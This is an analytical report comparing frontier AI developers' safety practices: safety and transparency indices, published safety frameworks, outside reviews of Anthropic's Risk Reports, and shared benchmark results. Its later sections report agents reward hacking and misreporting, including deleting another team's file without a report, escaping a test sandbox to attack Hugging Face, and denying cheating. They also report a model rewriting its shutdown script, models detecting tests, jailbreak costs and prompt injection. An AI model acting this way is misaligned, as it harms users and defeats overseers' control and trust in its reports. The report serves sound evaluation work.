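Two of the six indicators did not distinguish the companies, because none of the nine had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations or run a human uplift trial on the model in question. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Anthropic had run uplift trials on its previous model, Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the Index focuses on each company's current best model, a developer that runs these expensive trials on every second model could look careful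 or careless depending on when the Institute collects its evidence.

Weighting the domains equally also gives some indicators more influence than others. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four safety-framework indicators would count for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators for less than 2%.

### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

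The Index covers three Chinese companies and concentrates on one model from each. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It asked a much narrower question than the Index, which was whether the developer had published a safety evaluation that SemiAnalysis could match to each specific model.

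Only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a safety result, and nine of those (1.1% of all releases) had it by launch day. The delay matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw after launch. Another 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no result for the particular model, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for the remaining 813.

These totals combine four established companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) with five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun), so they don't show whether small or large developers publish results more often.

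The rate also depends on how one counts variants. Developers often release the same basic model in several sizes, or in versions adapted for coding or conversation. Suppose each variant counts as a separate model, and two developers each publish a safety evaluation of their best model. The one that releases nothing else scores 100%, while the one that also releases nine smaller variants without separate evaluations scores 10% for the same safety work.

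The nine Chinese developers averaged about 95 releases each, so many were probably variants. If developers tend to evaluate only the main version, counting every release makes them look less open than counting only main versions would.

The total also includes releases from 2021 and 2022, before any developer had published a safety framework, and probably many small models that posed little danger. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figures don't show how American or European developers would do if all their variants were counted too. The low number of results available by launch is harder to excuse, since a developer that has tested a model could publish at least a summary that day.

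### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition of a yearly survey, scores 13 of their developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it after release. Only some of them concern safety, and a company can also earn points for disclosing its energy use or the languages in its training data.

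IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Among frontier AI developers, Anthropic ranked highest, followed by Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta about the same, and Alibaba 26. Mistral scored about 17, judging by the average Wan and colleagues give for the bottom three. They didn't score Z.ai.

This order mostly matches the one in the AI Safety Index. For the eight companies in both, the rank correlation is about 0.8, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Both rankings place Anthropic first among these eight, and xAI and Mistral in the bottom three.

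DeepSeek is the main exception. It is second from last in the AI Safety Index but roughly level with Meta on transparency. A likely reason is that 34 of the 100 transparency indicators concern the resources used to build a model, and DeepSeek has written openly about its technical methods. Those disclosures don't show whether anyone tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons.

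Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored Meta on Llama 4, OpenAI on o3 and xAI on Grok 3, all of which are now old models. Meta has since released Muse Spark and published a long safety report with it.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Part of the drop came from changes to the test. The researchers added new indicators, raised the standard for several old ones, and scored four companies for the first time, all of which came in below the new average. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but left the work to the researchers in 2025.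 The scores are therefore better for comparing companies within 2025 than for measuring how much any of them changed.

The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not near the frontier. Writer and AI21 Labs are also far smaller than Google or Meta, so a company evidently doesn't need a huge staff to document its models well. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and less on industry-wide incentives. That may understate the role of customers. All three leaders sell mainly to businesses, and a bank or hospital has good reason to ask what went into a model before buying it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the companies wanting to avoid a very low ranking but gaining little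 from a high one.

### How far the rankings can be relied on

Small differences in AI Safety Index scores mean very little. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, and not every reviewer graded every domain. If one of four reviewers raised a company from a D to a D+ in a single domain, its overall score would rise by about 0.0125, which is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much more reliable, because every reviewer would have to raise Meta by about two steps in every domain to close it, for example from a D+ to a C.

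The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a firm's general reputation could have influenced them. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. According to Future of Life Institute biographies, David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel with other priorities might have given more weight to privacy or bias and less to existential safety. But Anthropic and OpenAI would probably still have led, because they are at or near the top in every domain.

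A bigger problem is that both indices depend heavily on published documents. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it can't assess how well they protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will look worse than one that tests carelessly but publishes a lot. DeepSeek got an F for safety frameworks partly because it had none. According to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, it published a risk policy around the start of December. The policy should raise DeepSeek's next grade even if its testing hasn't changed yet.

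This bias could affect small developers more, since a lab with 100 staff has fewer people to write reports. But it can't explain all the low scores, because Alibaba and xAI have plenty of money for documentation, and some of the documents are short. Anthropic is the only company in the Index that publishes both the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and a full description of how its models should behave. Developers already have to write these instructions to run their chatbots, so publishing them takes almost no extra work.

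The survey introduces a similar bias. The five companies that answered it rank above the four that didn't. Companies with good practices probably have more reason to reply, but replying also helps a company's score, because answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators and the answers can supply evidence for other domains. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, about which companies often publish little. A developer gets no credit for a sensible internal policy if it neither publishes the policy nor answers the survey.

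The Institute also campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and some of the indicators reflect its views. On one, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company trying to build such a system is unlikely to sign, so this indicator probably lowers every company's grade without changing the ranking. If reviewers weighted the information-sharing indicators equally, this one and the survey indicator together could change an overall score by at most about 0.13 points. Only Z.ai and Alibaba have scores close enough for that to swap their places.

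The Institute's views may have more influence on the grades for lobbying. Reviewers marked OpenAI and Google DeepMind down for opposing or obstructing AI safety laws and gave Anthropic credit for generally supporting them. Someone who thinks those laws are badly designed would grade the companies differently. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a useful check because university researchers run it and it doesn't reward companies for supporting a ban. It ranks the companies in a similar order, but this doesn't rule out a bias towards companies that publish more, since the index measures publication directly.

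Neither index shows much about companies' private testing, and Chinese developers almost certainly do some. Chinese rules require certain AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, and companies submit the results to regulators rather than the public. Developers can also register models for voluntary safety tests run by CAICT, a government research institute, which planned to issue certificates and publicise results after its 2026 round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But the Future of Life Institute says no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the severe risks of frontier models. A Chinese model could therefore pass its mandatory assessment without anyone testing whether it can help make a weapon.

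Western developers keep some results private as well. OpenAI told the Institute that some evaluators, including the British and American government institutes, prefer not to publish their full findings. But OpenAI named the organisations that tested GPT-5.5 and the risks they looked at, so readers know that the tests took place. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral gave no such information about outside testing of their models in the Index, so readers can't tell whether any was done privately.

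## What do their published safety frameworks require?

The large developers' safety frameworks mostly contain the same kinds of promises. They differ in how precise the conditions are and in who judges whether the company has met them, though this is usually the company itself.

### Following a model through Anthropic's framework

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, covers four risk areas: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research.

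Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company's own specialists look for this ability. The policy contains no fixed list of tests or pass marks because the company found that specific methods go out of date as models improve.

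Above the threshold, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the ones it introduced in 2025, with exemptions only for trusted users. It also promises to keep looking for ways around the filters, to pay outsiders who find them, and to protect the model's weights from theft.

The specialists then write up the evidence, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake and chooses most of the directors. Neither has to approve the decision unless it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already about as dangerous, in which case both must.

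Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, and a broader Risk Report every three to six months. It may remove sensitive material from the public version but must disclose the removal. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

Anthropic's policy firmly commits it to delaying a model in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

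A model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Since July, a large speed-up from AI tools doesn't count if something else slows progress enough to keep the overall pace level. This is the most measurable of Anthropic's thresholds, but someone still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the tools.

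### How the large developers compare

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include protections for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine set times for testing, and nine set conditions for halting a release, while eight set conditions for halting development. Seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which tests can underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

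The table applies METR's findings to eight large developers. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and some of the others have probably changed theirs too.

| Developer | Elements (of 9) | What counts as dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons | Condition for halting release | Condition for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Yes | Yes |
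| OpenAI | 9 | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | Extra expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 9 | The model "uniquely" enables an attack | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 9 | Meaningful help, on a four-level scale | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 8 | Material help beyond public research and tools | Yes | No |
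| xAI | 6 | Numerical test scores | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 5 | No capability threshold | No | Yes |

A company's wealth doesn't explain how many of the nine elements its framework includes. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, includes five, while G42 in the United Arab Emirates includes all nine.

Most of the thresholds depend on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed one. The main exception is xAI, whose August 2025 framework set numerical limits. One was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous questions, which anyone with the questions could check. But that figure measures how often the model refuses, and a user who gets around the refusals may still have access to a very capable model.

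The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, so its threshold stays the same regardless of what competitors release. Amazon uses whatever is publicly available, so a model that would have crossed its threshold one year might not cross it the next, because another company had released something similar.

Executives usually make the final decision on a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Microsoft and Amazon also leave the decision to senior executives. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to an appropriate "corporate governance body". Nvidia describes risk teams with the authority to intervene in launches, and xAI planned to give each risk an "owner". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety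 Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

Developers also use powerful models internally before they release them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. Under its policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed. OpenAI requires security controls during development once a model reaches its "High" threshold, but requires full safeguards during development only if the model reaches the more extreme "Critical" threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its automated-research thresholds. Meta promises to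 stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Amazon and xAI had no condition for halting development, so their promises protected the public mainly after release.

Commitments to outside audit are weaker still. METR credits every framework with some accountability, but it counts stated intentions. Anthropic promises to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, though not whether its judgements about risk were right. It must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for outside evaluation when the company thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible. Microsoft's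 framework relies on the company's internal auditors and board.

Some companies have gone further in practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

### Scoring the frameworks against other industries

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the same twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned that practice into 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each one. They published each score with the passages and reasoning behind it, so companies can dispute specific scores.

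Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do far better by adopting practices already in use at other companies.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (protections) | 21% | 54% |
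| Identification (finding possible risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (setting limits and measuring against them) | 17% | 39% |

Governance probably has the most room for improvement because companies can copy practices such as audit committees from banks and other industries, whereas nobody has a proven way to measure the chance that an AI system will escape human control. Most companies scored close to zero on planning for risks that nobody has thought of yet, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks refer to "severe" or "acceptable" risk instead of setting a measurable limit, such as a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills more than a certain number of people.

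The ranking doesn't follow company size. Anthropic ranked above Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which are all far larger. The scores for having a senior executive in charge of risk are even harder to explain by size. Anthropic got 75%, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere got 25%, and the other eight companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, got 0%. Cohere's last place overall is consistent with smaller companies doing worse, but its framework is largely about harms such as malware and discrimination, so it would have lost marks in a study of catastrophic risk whatever its size.

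The percentages are low partly because the study uses a demanding standard, which comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Like the AI Safety Index, the study depends on what companies have written down. Anthropic's 34% applies to a policy it replaced in February 2026.

### Clauses about competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all left themselves some room to consider competitors' models when deciding how much protection their own models need.

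OpenAI's framework has the most explicit clause on relaxing safeguards in response to other developers. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can reduce its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework lets it lower the security around a model's weights if similar public models have weaker security.

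Under Meta's framework, a model is critical only if an attack would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this threshold could exclude two equally dangerous models from different companies, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other.

The argument for these clauses is that protections are expensive and may achieve little if an attacker can go elsewhere. If a free model already explains how to make a pathogen, a second company's refusal to explain it inconveniences customers and prevents few attacks. Anthropic similarly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models.

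Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when the argument applies. A developer would have to evaluate a competitor's model accurately, though it often struggles to evaluate its own, and find out about protections that the competitor may keep secret. Even with perfect information, a second unprotected model could add risk. Some attackers won't know about the first one or will find it hard to use, and others could combine the two. Accidents such as harmful medical advice increase with the number of users. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

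The rule is more worrying when many companies follow it, because one careless release gives every competitor a reason to relax its safeguards, and each company that does so gives the next one another reason. OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's slows this down, but still allows them to fall most of the way to that developer's level. If ten companies in turn each accept a change that looks unimportant because it raises total risk by only 3%, the total rises by about a third.

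These clauses also give small developers influence over large ones. Microsoft's framework compares the company's tools with others, explicitly including open-weight models, which stay available for good. By releasing such a model, a lab with a few hundred staff could permanently change the comparison for a company with hundreds of thousands.

Anthropic has since replaced its clause. If it cites competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead despite high risk across the industry, it must now publish its comparison with them and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Publication makes the reasoning easier to criticise. It also needs extra approval from its board and trust, which makes the justification harder to use casually. But Anthropic gave up its earlier commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what others did.

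### How far outsiders can check compliance

It is easy to check whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on time, but much harder to check whether their conclusions are right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers and that unknown, severe misalignment is very unlikely.

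*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, says that the report runs to 186 pages and that Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. A developer can evidently fall short of its own framework for most of a year without knowing it, and outsiders had even less chance of finding out.

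Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

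Anthropic deserves less credit for this agreement than it might seem, because limited ability is not a result of safety work and offers less protection as models become more capable. The review also shows the limits of published evidence, since someone who read only the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic more sharply about automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

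The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report gave different impressions of how close AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. When a threshold depends on a doubling, an estimate this close means that a reasonable change of method could decide whether the threshold is met. Anthropic's own conclusion about the automated-research threshold also determines whether it must get a full outside review.

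Anthropic announced shortly before its stock-market listing in November that it had activated part of its safety framework, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

METR's access has improved since the October review. Six of its staff now have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, the public could not check much of the reasoning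 behind METR's published conclusion.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to serve as a check on Anthropic. It shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its employees have close friends at the companies. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who live with its employees or have family or romantic ties to them, but it doesn't cover friendship. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its regulator this way, and unlike a regulator, METR can't stop a release.

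## How do their models behave when given the same tests?

Another way to compare developers is to give their models the same tests, which doesn't favour companies that publish a lot. Several organisations did this on a large scale in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-graded companies in the AI Safety Index, usually did best. Google's results varied widely between models and xAI's were poor, although both companies are well funded.

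### How often agents cheat

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software much as a person would. Sometimes it finds a way to get a high score, or to make the task look finished, without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

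That example comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 benchmarks that the security start-up launched in December 2026. Its cheating benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. The benchmark counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training data.

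| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Several | Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
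| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Nvidia is much larger than Moonshot, so size doesn't explain why both ranked among the worst.

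Small differences in this ranking mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between Grok 4.7 and these three models is too large for an error of that size to explain.

The wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With these, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A benchmark with different wording could therefore rank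 the same models in a different order.

Deleting a file does limited harm, but the main reason for measuring such behaviour is that it may predict worse behaviour when more is at stake (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

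The two best-ranked companies had serious failures of this kind months before. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute gave five frontier models the same hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Both companies have since released new models. They may have fixed much of the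 problem, or Gray Swan's everyday tasks may not provoke the same behaviour.

### How much effort it takes to get dangerous help

Other tests measure how well a model's safeguards stop someone from getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Most safeguards fail eventually, so testers learn more by measuring how much effort it takes to break them than by checking whether they can be broken.

In July, FAR.AI, an American research group, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A more skilled or patient attacker might still defeat those two. Grok 4.5 was near the top of the Intelligence Index that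 month, so anyone who got past its safeguards could use a very capable model.

Money probably doesn't explain the difference. FAR.AI published a proposed minimum standard alongside its results, containing only defences that competing developers already use. xAI and Google could have copied them. However, the comparison covers only one model per company and none from Meta, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

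Gray Swan tested the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models and measured the chance that a single attempt to defeat them succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%. Attackers can try repeatedly, so even small chances matter. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of defeating the chemical safeguards after about 50 attempts on Astra and about 12 on Neon.

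Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are, so a company's reputation can't influence the result as it might in the AI Safety Index. In November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. They succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

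Google does much better against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test. Nvidia's Nemotron again did badly, with a 94.3% success rate for attackers, apparently when they had up to 15 attempts. A bank that wants an agent to read its customers' emails might reasonably choose a Gemini model, while a government worried about chemical weapons would find OpenAI's figures more reassuring.

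A model that refused every request would do very well on tests of chemical and biological safeguards but would be useless. To correct for this, the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1 combines the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses with the percentage of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). If refusals counted for two-thirds of the score, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests but answered only 60% of harmless ones would score about 85. One that refused 90% and answered 95% would score about 92, although it let through five times as many harmful requests.

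Whether the second model is safer depends on the harm. One extra answer about making a pathogen could matter more than thousands of needless refusals to students. The index covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. It concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, including weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It measures only how models answer requests, so it wouldn't detect an agent deleting the wrong file.

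Both testing companies have some ties to the AI industry. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from other developers including Reflection AI and Naver. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### What open-weight models lose without filters

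Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without the filters a provider would normally add. It does this to copy what a determined attacker would do with each. This compares the danger fairly, but it can make an open-weight developer look careless even when its own online service is well protected.

Trained refusals are the only safeguard stored in a model's weights, so a downloaded copy comes without the developer's filters and monitoring. If the developer later discovers a weakness in the refusals, it can't fix the copies people already have.

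Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much difference the missing protections make. Concordia, a Beijing safety consultancy, tested the August version of DeepSeek's main open-weight model with and without these protections, which it calls guardrails. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), Concordia ran 36 evaluations: 16 of dangerous abilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack.

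In one test, the model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off when the task was done. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When Concordia attacked the model's safeguards and adapted the attacks as it went, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. The largest improvement was smaller than the largest fall, so in some areas the guardrails made up only part of the loss.

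DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas that Concordia examined. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study, which included Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. But a less capable model that anyone can misuse may do more harm than a stronger one behind good filters. Concordia tested the model only through an online interface, so it didn't measure how dangerous the model would be if someone retrained the weights.

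DeepSeek paid for the study, but the results are easier to trust because it agreed the fee in advance and had no right to review, change or block the findings. Anthropic, by contrast, could veto or redact METR's October review, though METR saw internal material that Concordia did not. Other testers found similar weaknesses. FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October a Chinese safety group found DeepSeek's latest model better controlled than earlier ones but still able to disable shutdown software. DeepSeek has since promised to test future models without guardrails before releasing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

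Missing filters probably explain less of the high cheating rates among open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests. A filter for questions about nerve agents won't stop an AI agent from deleting another team's file. The shutdown test shows that some guardrails do affect how agents act, but two closed models cheated more than any open one, so how a developer trains its model must matter a great deal.

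### Differences within one company

On Gray Swan's cheating test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The gap between these two Google models is almost 55 points, while Neon is only about 7 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Ranking companies by their best model would put Google right behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but ranking them by their worst would put it last.

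Some of this is progress over time. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. That 10-point improvement is three times the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models, so comparing one company's new model with another's old one may mostly reflect when they were released. Release dates don't explain everything, though, since Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen only six days before Neon, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often.

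Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, and customers often choose cheap models for large volumes of routine work. A company that puts most of its safety effort into its best model could rank well while many of its customers use a less reliable one. FAR.AI's comparison and the AI Safety Index each focus on one model per company, so they can't show this. Gray Swan publishes results for each model, which is more useful to a buyer but doesn't settle how to combine them into a judgement about the developer.

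### Models that recognise tests

All these results are less reliable if models can detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently when they do. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a June study in which Neo Research, a Singapore lab, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai with fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored close to 80%.

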